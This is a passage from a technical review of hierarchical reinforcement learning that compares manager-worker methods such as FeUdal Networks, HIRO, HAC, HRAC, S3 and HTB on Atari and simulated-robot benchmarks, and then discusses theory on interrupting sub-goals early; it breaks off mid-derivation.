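A score of 2,600 on Montezuma's Revenge was impressive for a hierarchical agent in 2017, but it is low by current standards. Lintunen and Machado trained an agent called Wayfarer, which learns options for travelling between weakly connected parts of a game. Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 1,829 for DreamerV3, a strong flat agent, and 4,753 for the human reference player. It trained for 50 million steps in total, while FeUdal Networks solved the first room within 200 million.

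Wayfarer runs each option until it ends, which happens with probability 0.2 at every step, so options last five steps on average. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, it strongly preferred options soon after discovering a room and switched to single actions as the room became familiar. In that run, the hierarchy was most useful for exploring and became less important as the agent learned.

Lintunen and Machado criticise methods such as FeUdal Networks for relying on the task's reward to discover sub-goals, because these methods have nothing to learn from until the agent finds some reward. Klissarov and colleagues similarly argue that a manager that has rarely received reward may set goals that do not help the worker improve.

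The highest scores on this game come from methods without a manager and a worker. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports an average of 196,312 points, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore, the best earlier method without game-specific knowledge. Its program explores with many copies of the game and repeatedly resets the less successful copies to the most promising state. It then trains an agent to reproduce the best discoveries and improve on them.

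Even this method holds its choices for a while, since each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 3 to 20 steps. But the results show that an agent can do very well in Montezuma's Revenge without sub-goals if it explores efficiently and the simulator allows resets, which are usually unavailable to a physical robot.

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, object to rewarding the worker for the task itself, because if the worker can learn the task directly, it is unclear how much the manager contributes. Their system, Director, rewards the worker only for matching the goal, and it still learned successfully on Atari games and 3D mazes. Adding the task's reward to the worker's, as FeUdal Networks does, improved Director further.

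Director also differs in that its manager chooses a goal every eight steps and holds it in between, and its goals are absolute latent states instead of directions. The poor result for absolute goals in 2017 therefore does not hold in general. Director learns a model that predicts future latent states and trains both levels on imagined experience, which may make absolute goals easier to reach. Hafner and colleagues also changed the cosine reward so that the worker has to match the goal's length as well as its direction. When the reward depended only on direction, the worker tended to stay near the origin, where a small movement was enough to point the state vector in any direction.

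### One manager and several workers

In FeUdal Networks, the manager directs one worker. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, applied the manager-worker structure to separate agents that act at the same time. The manager receives the task's reward and sends each worker a message that determines what the worker is rewarded for. In a room with three objects, for example, the manager might choose from three messages, each rewarding the worker for being close to a different object. The designer fixes the meaning of every message in advance, and the manager learns which one to send.

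This helps agents coordinate. For example, in a game where two players each choose A or B, both receive 1 point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Two outcomes are equally good, so independent players may keep choosing the same letter. If one player is the manager, it can reward the other for choosing A and then choose B itself.

The first simulated task has a speaker and a listener. The listener can move and see coloured landmarks, but does not know which one is its target. The speaker sees the target's colour but cannot move or see the listener. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. They compared this hierarchy with DDPG, where each agent learns separately, and MADDPG, where each agent's critic has access to all agents' observations and actions during training. In both of these systems, all agents share the task's reward.

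If an untrained manager picks one of 12 landmarks at random on every step, it repeats its previous choice only one time in 12, so the worker has almost no chance to reach any of them. To address this, Ahilan and Dayan first trained the worker for 10,000 episodes while keeping the manager's policy fixed. They also held each message for 8 steps of a 25-step episode.

The table shows average reward per episode after 100,000 training episodes. Values closer to zero are better. The last column is for an agent that simply moves to the centre of the landmarks.

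| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and three landmarks, MADDPG did slightly better than the feudal system and learned in less than half the time. The feudal system did better when there were more landmarks or more listeners. With ten listeners, neither of the other methods did better than going to the centre.

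Repeating messages mattered more than training the worker first. Without repeats, the feudal system did about as well as MADDPG with 12 landmarks, and even one repeat improved it greatly. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG, whose messages were not goals and did not affect any agent's reward.

This is good evidence that holding a sub-goal helps a worker learn, but the task could not show the harm of holding it too long. The target never changes during an episode, and the speaker observes only its colour. A perfect manager would therefore send the same message at every step, so any change of sub-goal is a mistake. If the target had sometimes moved at step 10, a message held until step 16 would have sent the listener the wrong way for six steps.

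In a second task, three workers had to cover three target landmarks, ignore three decoys and avoid colliding with each other. Only the manager could see which landmarks were targets. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and both alternatives had over four times as many collisions as the feudal team. In a test with one far target and two near ones, where one worker was lighter and therefore faster, the manager always sent that worker to the far target.

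Two features of the design may explain part of these gains. The feudal system started with messages that already referred to landmarks, while the other methods had to invent a code. In the second task, only the feudal workers involved in a collision were penalized, whereas the other methods shared the penalty across all agents. That makes it easier for a feudal worker to learn which of its own movements cause collisions, whatever the manager does.

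### Hierarchies built on graphs

*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Khehra and Cini, 2023) returned to several levels of management, using them to control a simulated robot's body. Each limb has a worker, sub-managers coordinate groups of limbs, and one manager directs the sub-managers. The hierarchy is a graph, and neighbouring members of the same level can exchange information. On a humanoid and a two-legged walker, this system outperformed both a version without a hierarchy and a hierarchical version without communication between neighbours. On simpler bodies, it did about as well as the version without a hierarchy, probably because their limbs need less coordination.

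Marzi and colleagues also directly tested the effect of holding goals for several steps. In a separate task, workers had to label the points of a network so that each community had its own label. The top manager held its goals for 10 steps and the sub-managers held theirs for 5. When all the managers chose goals at every step instead, performance fell slightly for communities of 10 points and drastically for communities of 40. With only four runs per setting, the size of the effect is uncertain. The network also stays the same during an episode, so, as in Ahilan and Dayan's first task, no outside events would reward a faster response.

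*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach to teams of separate agents. The hierarchy can depend on the agents' locations, with each sub-manager responsible for part of the environment. A worker that moves into another part then gets a different sub-manager, much as the agent did when it crossed a border in Dayan and Hinton's maze.

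## Learning from stored experience while the worker changes

FeUdal Networks learn from each stretch of experience soon after it happens, then discard it. That works in an Atari simulator, where an agent can play for hundreds of millions of steps, but it is too wasteful for a physical robot. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can also learn from the experience of earlier versions of the agent, so they keep it in a replay buffer and reuse it many times.

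In a hierarchy, old experience can mislead the manager. Each of the manager's records contains a starting state, a sub-goal, the reward over the holding period and the state at the end. Suppose the delivery robot's manager sets a sub-goal five metres down a corridor early in training. The worker can barely walk and covers only 1.8 metres before the manager chooses again. After more training, the worker would cover 3.75 metres. The old record no longer shows where this sub-goal leads, so a manager that learns from it may undervalue the sub-goal.

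Klissarov and colleagues write that researchers still have a limited theoretical and experimental understanding of this problem. A simple solution is to train the worker first and then freeze it, but a frozen worker cannot learn new skills when the agent reaches an unfamiliar part of the environment. HIRO and HAC instead correct the manager's records while both levels keep learning.

### Relative sub-goals in HIRO

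*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In HIRO, a sub-goal is a desired change in the robot's position and the angles of its body and limbs. HIRO sets goals directly in terms of these observations, whereas FeUdal Networks have to learn the space in which they set goals, so HIRO's worker receives a meaningful intrinsic reward from the first step of training.

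The manager chooses a new sub-goal g every c steps. In between, a fixed formula updates it as the robot moves:

g(t+1) = h = s(t) + g(t) − s(t+1)

For example, suppose the robot is at (2, 1) and the manager sets the sub-goal (3, 0). The target is then (5, 1).

| Step | Position | Sub-goal | Position + sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (5, 1) |
| 1 | (2.5, 1.2) | (2.5, −0.2) | (5, 1) |
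| 2 | (3.2, 1.1) | (1.8, −0.1) | (5, 1) |

To revise the sub-goal, the manager would have to choose a different target, such as (2, 6), which it can do only at the end of a holding period. Here the target stays the same, so the manager has not revised the sub-goal.

The worker's intrinsic reward is the negative of its distance to the target, so it is −2.51 after the first step and −1.80 after the second. This kind of sub-goal has an end point, unlike the directions that FeUdal Networks uses as sub-goals, so the worker gains nothing by moving past it.

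### Finding a sub-goal that fits the old actions

HIRO corrects a manager's record by relabelling it with a sub-goal that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions. It gives each candidate sub-goal g̃ the score

−½ × the sum over the holding period of |a(i) − μ(s(i), g̃(i))|²

where a(i) is the recorded action and μ(s(i), g̃(i)) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state. The formula h updates the candidate at each step, just as it would update a real sub-goal. If the worker explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actions, this score is the log-probability of the recorded actions, up to scaling and a constant.

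The corridor example shows how this works with a holding period of two steps. The old worker moved a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so with a sub-goal of 5 metres it moved 1 metre and then 0.8 metres. The current worker moves half the remaining distance at each step.

| Candidate sub-goal | Current worker's two actions | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the original) | 2.5, 2.0 | 3.69 |
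| 1.8 (the distance covered) | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 2.2 (a random candidate) | 1.1, 0.6 | 0.05 |

HIRO would choose 2.2 and train the manager on a record in which this sub-goal takes the robot 1.8 metres. The current worker would actually cover 1.65 metres with that sub-goal, so the corrected record is approximate, but it is much closer than the original.

In the experiments, HIRO compared ten candidates for each record: the original sub-goal, the change in state that happened, and eight random sub-goals around that change.

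Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original sub-goal and weighting each record by how likely the current worker was to take the recorded actions, relative to the old worker. This is correct on average, but the weight is the product of the ratios for every step in the holding period. If the current worker is 0.8 times as likely to take each of ten actions, the weight is 0.11, and if it is 1.25 times as likely, the weight is 9.3. A few records can therefore dominate the learning, and the method did not work well in practice.

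### The ant tasks

HIRO's four test tasks have become common benchmarks. In Ant Gather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, walking straight towards the target pushes a movable block into the robot's path, so the robot has to go around and push the block from the side. In Ant Fall, the robot must push a block into a gap so that it can walk across.

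Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO for 10 million steps in each of ten runs and took the best policy from each run. Success averaged 99% on Ant Maze, 92% on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall. On Ant Gather, the average score was 3.02, with one point for each apple and minus one for each bomb. HIRO did well on the navigation tasks after only a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of operating a real robot. A flat agent made almost no progress.

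An imitation of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three navigation tasks, but this is not a fair test of the original system. The original code was unavailable, so Nachum and colleagues added its main features to HIRO. They left out the manager's dilated memory because the ant tasks did not seem to need it, although Vezhnevets and colleagues had found that their agent failed completely without it. The comparison is better evidence about individual features. For example, when HIRO set goals in a learned space instead of the space of the robot's observations, success fell to zero on every navigation task.

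Relabelling mattered less than HIRO's full name, "hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction", might suggest. Without it, the system still did quite well, and the correction brought a clear benefit only on Ant Push and Ant Fall. (Nachum and others later investigated why this kind of hierarchy helps at all.)

Training the worker for 2 million steps and then freezing it worked better than HIRO on Ant Gather, where the robot needs much the same skills throughout. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, which require different movements at different stages. The result on Ant Gather suggests that relabelling does not fully solve the problem of a changing worker.

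### Training the manager for a perfect worker

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) introduced a different approach, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC trains each manager as if the level below could already reach any nearby sub-goal. It does this by replacing each missed sub-goal in the manager's record with the state the worker actually reached, called a hindsight action.

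In the corridor example, HAC would change the sub-goal from 5 metres to 1.8 metres, while HIRO would change it to 2.2 metres. The HAC record then pairs a sub-goal of 1.8 metres with a movement of 1.8 metres, which is what a perfect worker would achieve, so the record does not go out of date as the worker improves. HIRO's label describes the current worker, so it has to be updated as the worker changes.

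The disadvantage is that the manager's reward cannot depend on the route. HAC's manager receives −1 for each sub-goal until the agent completes the task, and 0 when it does. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* gives the example of two workers that reach the same place, one collecting a reward of 1 on the way and the other collecting 10. The manager cannot tell from where the first worker ended up how much a better worker would have collected. This would be a problem in Ant Gather, where the task is to collect apples along the way.

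HAC also changes the task's goal in copies of its records. If the robot was supposed to reach the office but ended up in the canteen, a copy treats the canteen as the destination. Every sequence then gives the agent at least one example of success, even if it has never completed the real task. These hindsight goals help at every level, because a worker that misses its sub-goal can still learn how to reach where it ended up.

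The manager cannot learn from either kind of hindsight that a sub-goal is too far away. The corrected records contain only places the worker has reached, so the manager's network estimates the value of all other places without data, and some estimates are too high. HAC therefore tests 30% of its sub-goals. During a test, the worker follows its policy without random exploration. If the worker fails to reach the sub-goal, the manager receives an extra record with the original sub-goal and a penalty of −H, where H is the maximum number of attempts.

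The penalty also favours sub-goals that the current worker can reach. Suppose a perfect worker could reach a sub-goal, giving it a value of −3 for the manager, but the current worker always misses it. With H = 10, if a tenth of the relevant records are penalties and the rest give −3, the manager learns a value of about 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−10) = −3.7. The manager becomes somewhat less likely to choose this sub-goal but does not rule it out, so the worker can still practise reaching it.

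Without tests, the managers always learned to set sub-goals that were too far away. Penalising every miss, even when the worker was exploring at random, also worked much worse than HAC's usual method. Levy and colleagues suggest that these managers set sub-goals that were too close, so they had to learn longer sequences.

### HAC's step limit and results

A HAC manager regains control when the worker reaches the sub-goal or has made H attempts, or when the agent reaches a goal set at a higher level. This is more flexible than HIRO's schedule because the manager does not have to wait after a success. But if the sub-goal has become impossible, the manager still has to wait until the worker uses up its attempts.

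The wait can be much longer with more levels. Levy and colleagues used H = 10 in their three-level hierarchies for simulated robots. The middle level can therefore set up to ten sub-goals, each lasting up to ten actions, before the top manager chooses again. A bad choice at the top can cost 100 actions. (A later experiment let HAC choose again at every step.)

Levy and colleagues tested HAC in grid worlds and on a simulated pendulum, robot arm and ant. Three levels did better than two in every task, and two did better than a flat agent that also used hindsight goals. HAC was the first system to learn three levels at the same time in tasks with continuous states and actions.

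A two-level version of HAC also did much better than HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and an ant task. Levy and colleagues point out that HIRO has no hindsight goals, and that its manager may not be able to learn much until the worker's behaviour stabilises. However, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared only the relabelling methods on a U-shaped ant maze and found that both sped up learning, but HIRO's did better. HAC's advantage in the earlier tests may therefore have come from the rest of its design, or from tasks where success was the only reward.

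### Keeping sub-goals within reach

A manager can avoid many bad records by not setting distant sub-goals. On an open grid, an agent that moves one cell at a time can reach 221 cells within ten steps, including its starting cell. If the grid has 10,000 cells, about 98% of the possible sub-goals are out of reach.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed HRAC, a system that discourages such sub-goals. They define the distance from s to s′ as the expected number of steps the best policy would need to get there. A sub-goal is k-step adjacent if this distance is at most k, the holding period. Straight-line distance would not work because two places can be a metre apart on opposite sides of a wall.

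They prove that this restriction does not lower the best achievable performance if the environment is deterministic and the worker is optimal. Suppose a sub-goal is 40 steps away and k is 10. The worker will take the first ten steps of a shortest path before the manager chooses again. If the manager instead sets the tenth state on that path as the sub-goal, the worker can take the same ten steps, because any part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. The same argument works for the next ten steps, so for every sequence of distant sub-goals there is an equally good sequence of nearby ones.

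In an environment with random events, the restriction can rule out useful sub-goals. For example, a lift usually takes 30 steps to arrive but is sometimes already waiting, so the floor above is more than ten steps away on average, though the robot can occasionally get there in ten. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow every sub-goal the agent has any chance of reaching within k steps. They prove that the loss from this wider restriction has an upper limit that depends on how the environment moves from state to state.

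In practice, HRAC has to learn which places are adjacent. It keeps track of which places the agent has travelled between in at most k steps, using trips by many earlier versions of the worker. It then trains a network to estimate distances between other places. A manager that sets a sub-goal at distance d incurs a penalty of

η × max(d/k − 1, 0)

where η controls the strength of the penalty. With k = 10, a sub-goal 15 steps away costs 0.5η and one 8 steps away costs nothing.

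HRAC did about as well as HIRO on a grid maze and better on the other four tasks, including three with the ant. It also did better than a version that gave the manager a negative reward for distant sub-goals, as HAC does. The manager can use the gradient of HRAC's penalty to tell which way to move the sub-goal, whereas it can tell from a negative reward only that the choice was bad. HRAC kept its advantage over HIRO when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the ant's position at every step.

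The designers of these experiments made HRAC's task somewhat easier by defining sub-goals as positions on a two-dimensional map. Keeping track of which sub-goals are adjacent would be much harder if each one also had to specify the angle of every joint.

### Choosing sub-goals with predictable results

A worker may be able to reach a sub-goal, but not reliably. *S3* gives the example of a manager choosing between a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker might get through the doorway, but it is much more likely to reach the junction. *S3* adds a reward to HRAC that encourages the manager to choose sub-goals with more predictable results.

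A neural network learns to predict the state at the end of the holding period from the current state and the sub-goal. Its prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct outcomes. For example, if the robot tries the doorway, it may be equally likely to get through and finish at about 10 metres or get stuck and finish at about 4. If each outcome has a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 3² = 10, because each outcome is centred 3 metres from the overall average of 7. If the robot heads for the junction instead, it may finish at the same average of 7 metres but with a variance of only 1, which makes the result much more predictable.

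S3 turns this variance into a potential, Φ = −β × variance, and adds the change in Φ to the manager's reward. With β = 0.1, Φ is −1 for the doorway and −0.1 for the junction. Suppose the manager chooses the junction, then the doorway, then another junction with the same variance. Ignoring discounting, the doorway adds −0.9 to the manager's reward and the second junction adds +0.9. S3 argues that these changes do not affect which policy is best because they cancel out over time.

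But the paper also says that S3 makes the manager risk-averse. If the changes cancel out, the extra reward can make the manager more cautious during training, but should not make risky sub-goals less attractive in the long run. In practice, the changes do not cancel exactly, because the prediction network keeps changing while the manager learns.

The paper compares S3 with HIRO and HRAC on three ant tasks. The table shows average success over five runs of 5 million steps, with standard errors.

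| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

S3 was clearly better only on Ant Fall, where a slightly wrong approach can leave the block in the wrong place or send the robot into the gap. The results on Ant Push are too uncertain to rank the systems. HRAC's average there equals its standard error, which can happen only if one of its five runs had some success and the other four had none. The three systems did about equally well on Ant Maze, where walking along a corridor is fairly predictable anyway.

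One possible objection to S3 is that a worker cannot get better at doorways if the manager avoids them. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar cycle in systems that learn where an option can start. After a few failures in one place, the agent stops using the option there, so the option's policy gets no practice in that place and cannot improve. On Ant Push, S3 seems to have avoided the worst version of this problem. The predicted end states moved closer to the manager's sub-goals during training, so the worker was not just becoming predictable by standing still.

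### Valuing a sub-goal over the time it has left

HIRO's relabelling also has the side effect of removing direct evidence about the sub-goal the manager chose. In the corridor example, it changes the sub-goal from 5 metres to 2.2, so the manager learns something about 2.2 but nothing directly about 5, which it may choose again. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* found that in trained systems that used relabelling, only 27.9% of the records still had their original sub-goal.

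The paper's method, HTB, learns from single steps as well as whole holding periods. A single step is easier to reuse because the environment responds to the action, not the sub-goal. If a robot turns its wheels and moves half a metre, the same turn would have moved it just as far under a different sub-goal. HTB can therefore use the same step to evaluate any sub-goal, provided the state contains everything that affects the result.

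To do this, HTB needs to know how long the sub-goal will last. Let Vₜ(s, g) be the expected task reward if the worker pursues g for t more steps and the manager then chooses again. For a holding period of ten steps, the value of taking action a first is

Qₜ(s, g, a) = expected value of r + Vₜ₋₁(s′, g′), if t > 1

Q₁(s, g, a) = expected value of r + γV₁₀(s′, new sub-goal)

where g′ is the same target after the formula h has updated it. If the episode ends, only r counts. The discount γ applies once per manager decision, not at every step.

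The value of a sub-goal can depend heavily on how much time remains before the manager chooses the next one. Suppose one sub-goal earns a reward of 1 at every step, but the manager will next choose a sub-goal that earns nothing. The first sub-goal is worth 2 with two steps left and 1 with one step left. A network that does not receive the remaining time as an input must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

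HTB combines these one-step updates with a longer calculation that uses the total reward over the rest of the holding period. In the main experiments, the longer calculation had a weight of 0.95 and the one-step update 0.05. For the longer calculation, HTB can relabel the sub-goal as HIRO does, using only the actions in the remaining steps. The one-step update always uses the original sub-goal.

After 10 million steps on Ant Fall, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 9.6% for the paper's own version of HIRO. The 95% interval for the difference was 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. On Ant Push, HTB averaged 14.0% and HIRO 0%, but the interval for the difference included zero. Removing the one-step updates lowered HTB's success on Ant Fall by 19.2 points. On a maze with sparse rewards, however, HTB succeeded in 19.4% of episodes, while a version without one-step updates succeeded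 in 35.0%.

Relabelling sometimes made performance much worse. On one version of a simpler task called Reacher, HTB succeeded 32.4% of the time with relabelling and 96.1% without it. Of 64 combinations of task and settings on Reacher, 60 did better without relabelling. On Ant Push and Ant Fall, the effect depended on the weight of the one-step updates. These results fit the 2018 finding that HIRO could do quite well without relabelling on easier tasks.

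### HIRO's scores in different papers

It is hard to say how much the newer methods improve on HIRO, because its scores vary so much between papers:

| Paper | Training steps | Runs | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | 10 | 92% | 66% |
| *S3* | 5 million | 5 | 13.4% | 5.9% |
| *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* | 10 million | 5 | 0% | 9.6% |

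Part of the difference may come from how the papers measured success. Nachum and colleagues used the best policy from each run, while the HTB paper used the policy at the end of training. The HTB paper also used a new implementation that does not exactly reproduce the original, and the S3 paper trained for half as long. Still, both S3 and HTB scored well below HIRO's original 66% on Ant Fall. The comparisons within each paper are evidence that the new features help under the same conditions, but they do not show that either system is better than HIRO at its best.

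### What changes during a task

All these methods can affect later behaviour by improving what the manager learns, but only some directly change which sub-goals it prefers or when it can choose one.

| Method | Change to training | Change to behaviour during a task |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO's relabelling | Fits the manager's old records to the current worker | None |
| HAC's hindsight actions and goals | Replace intended results with actual ones | None |
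| HAC's tests | Penalise sub-goals the worker misses | Stop the worker's random exploration during a test |
| HAC's step limit | Sets the length of a manager's decision | Returns control after success or H attempts |
| HRAC | Penalises distant sub-goals | The manager sets closer sub-goals |
| S3 | Rewards a move to more predictable sub-goals | The manager learns to favour safer sub-goals |
| HTB | Values sub-goals according to the time left | None, apart from better choices at the scheduled times |

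The managers in HIRO, HRAC, S3 and HTB all keep each sub-goal until its holding period ends, even if the robot finds the east door locked at step 4 of 10. S3's prediction network may have learned that the doorway is risky, but the system uses its predictions only to calculate rewards during training.

HTB comes closest to providing what a manager needs to change a sub-goal early. At step 4, V₆ for the east door estimates the value of trying for six more steps and then choosing again, while V₁₀ for the courtyard estimates the value of switching immediately. If V₁₀ is higher, that is a reason to abandon the door. HTB already learns both kinds of value but uses them only for training. They could help here only if the agent can observe that the door is locked. In the paper's versions of Ant Push and Ant Fall, the agent's observations do not include the block's position, so a manager might be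 unable to detect that the robot had just pushed it the wrong way.

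## What has been proved about abandoning a sub-goal early

Comparing V₆ with V₁₀ at the locked door applies a general rule. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that an agent never does worse by dropping an option when choosing again has a higher value than continuing, provided both values are correct and the behaviours it switches between stay fixed. Much of the later theory deals with agents that do not meet those conditions.

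### The interruption theorem

Suppose a trained manager follows a policy μ, which gives a probability for each option in each state. Q(s, o) is the expected discounted reward if the agent continues option o from state s until o ends, and then follows μ. V(s) is the expected discounted reward if it drops o in s and chooses again from μ. Both values assume that the agent runs every later option to its natural end.

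Now let the agent also end an option early in states where

Q(s, o) < V(s)

and leave everything else as it was. The theorem has two parts. From every state, the new behaviour is worth at least as much as the old one. From any state where the agent has some chance of interrupting an option, the new behaviour is worth strictly more.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point per step, with no discounting. After the handle fails to open the door, the robot needs another 60 steps on average if it keeps trying until the sub-goal ends, and 45 if it chooses again immediately. Then Q is −60 and V is −45, so switching saves 15 steps on average. If the handle fails on one trip in five, switching raises the value of setting off by 3 points.

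In the first step of the proof, the agent may interrupt only the current option, and afterwards it follows μ without further interruptions. If it doesn't interrupt, the probabilities and rewards are the same as before. If it interrupts in state s, its expected return from there is V(s) instead of the lower Q(s, o). The overall expected return therefore cannot fall.

The same argument applies to the next option. After the first option, the agent was going to follow μ without interruptions, and letting it interrupt one more option before it returns to μ cannot lower the value. Repeating the argument for the third option, the fourth and so on leads in the limit to an agent that may interrupt every option.

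The theorem also covers options whose behaviour depends on the time elapsed, such as a sub-goal with a holding period. In that case, Q depends on everything that has happened since the option began. Interrupting in any subset of the states where Q is below V gives an improvement, so an agent that knows the values in only some states can limit its switching to those.

Sutton and colleagues call interruption a "nearly free improvement" because working out the option values takes a lot of computation, but comparing a few of them at each step takes little. In the extreme case, the agent picks the best option again at every step and may never follow one for more than one step. The options are still useful, because the agent can often calculate their values much faster than the values of single actions.

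Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extended the theorem to tasks that never end, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. They tested interruption in a version of the four-room grid where the agent had only doorway options and the goal was not in a doorway. Without interruption, the best strategy was to go to the lower doorway and rely on the options' random moves near it to reach the goal. With interruption, the agent could head for that doorway from another side and drop the option next to the goal, and it collected reward at a higher rate in the experiment.

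### Landmarks, a moving mass and the weather

In the main example from 1999, an agent crosses an open plane in steps of length 0.01. It has seven options, each of which leads straight to a landmark and is available only within a certain distance of it. One landmark is at the goal. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent may interrupt an option, it turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and takes 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425 steps, so interruption removes 72% of the extra steps.

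In the second example, a mass has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at 1. The other brings it to rest at 2 and is available from any position beyond 0.5. Without interruption, the mass slows almost to a standstill at 1 and then speeds up again, which takes over 200 steps. An agent that can interrupt the first option switches to the second while the mass is still moving and needs only 121 steps.

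Neither example contains random events, so the agent learns nothing on the way that it could not have known at the start. Interruption helps because the available sub-goals are badly placed. A manager that could choose any point on the plane as a sub-goal could have planned the shorter route in advance. These results are evidence that stopping early can make up for a poor set of sub-goals, but they do not test how well an agent responds to a surprise.

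In an earlier paper that does include surprises, *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues simulated a plane that has to observe several sites and return to base before its fuel runs out. The sky over each site clouds over and clears at random, and the plane earns a reward for a site only if the sky is clear when it arrives. It loses 100 points if it crashes. The problem has about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action, but with one option for flying to each site and one for returning to base, there are only 874,800 combinations to evaluate.

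Interrupting the options gave the highest average reward of the three methods tested over 100 simulated missions. Flying every option to its end came second. The third method planned the best tour for the current weather, made a new plan whenever the weather changed, and had the lowest average reward.

The planner revised its plan at every relevant event but still did worse than an agent that never turned back halfway. Each new plan was based on the weather staying the same, whereas the option values reflected how often each site clouded over. In this task, good predictions mattered more than being able to change course, although the best agent had both.

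### Training for one way of running and using another

The interruption theorem takes the manager's values as given. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these values depend on how the manager expects the agent to behave. If the manager learned them while running every sub-goal to its end, it may have ruled out a route that is good only for an agent that can abandon a sub-goal early.

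Running every sub-goal to its end can cause two kinds of loss. The execution loss comes from doing this when the trained agent is in use. The policy loss comes from having trained the manager to work this way, and it can remain even if the agent is later free to choose at every step. Both losses occur in a small grid example.

The grid is a corridor around a rectangular block of walls. The agent starts at (4, 0), near the bottom right corner, and has to reach the top left corner at (0, 8). Going left takes 12 steps, 4 along the bottom and 8 up the side. Going right takes 14, with 1 to the corner, 8 up and 5 back along the top. The agent loses 1 point per step. The manager always sets sub-goals five cells away, so it has two to choose from, one in each direction.

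Two corners can speed up the journey. When the agent enters the bottom left corner, there is a 50% chance that it jumps ahead to (0, 2). When it enters the bottom right corner, there is a 50% chance that it jumps all the way to the top right corner at (5, 8). Liu and Jing calculate the average return for each combination of training and use:

| | Runs each sub-goal to its end | Chooses at every step |
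|---|---|---|
| Manager trained to run sub-goals to their end | −12 | −11 |
| Manager trained to choose at every step | −14 | −8 |

A manager trained to run each sub-goal to its end goes left, and its first sub-goal is (0, 1). If the agent jumps to (0, 2), it overshoots the sub-goal by one cell and has to go back down to (0, 1) before the manager can choose again, so the trip takes 12 steps with or without the jump. If the same manager may choose at every step, the agent continues upwards from (0, 2) and arrives after 10 steps. The average length of the 12-step and 10-step trips is 11 steps.

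A manager trained to choose at every step goes right. The agent reaches the corner in one step and, if it jumps, needs five more to reach the goal. If it does not jump, it takes one step up and one step back to enter the corner again. It jumps on half of its entries, on average, so it needs an average of one extra try, which adds two steps. The average total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps.

This manager does worst if the agent must finish every sub-goal. The first sub-goal is (5, 4), halfway up the right side. If the agent jumps to the top corner, it has to come down four cells to reach the sub-goal and then climb again. The trip takes 14 steps either way, so the agent no longer gains anything by taking the longer route to use the jump.

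The manager trained to finish its sub-goals also never learns how short the right-hand route could be. It estimates that this route takes 14 steps and the left takes 12. Letting it abandon sub-goals early after training saves only one step (the execution loss), and training it with that option saves three more (the policy loss).

Liu and Jing prove that the four returns come in this order (−8, −11, −12, −14), though some may be equal, in any two-level hierarchy where the worker is fixed and each manager is the best possible for the way it was trained. Much of the order follows from the definitions, since the best manager for a given way of running does at least as well in it as any other manager. The remaining part is that a manager trained to finish its sub-goals does at least as well when it chooses at every step, which is closely related to the interruption theorem.

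The interrupted agent switches sub-goals only after checking that switching is better, whereas Liu and Jing's agent chooses again at every step, whatever the values are. This is safe because its manager always makes the best choice. A manager that chose at random would do better to keep a sub-goal than to draw a new one at every step.

The policy loss can be reduced without interrupting the agent during training. When a manager learns from completed sub-goals, it can update the value of sub-goal g after each step as follows:

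Q(s, g) ← r + γ[(1 − β)Q(s′, g) + β max Q(s′, g′)]

Here β is the probability that g ends in s′, and the maximum is over all the sub-goals g′ it could set next. To learn the values for choosing at every step, it uses

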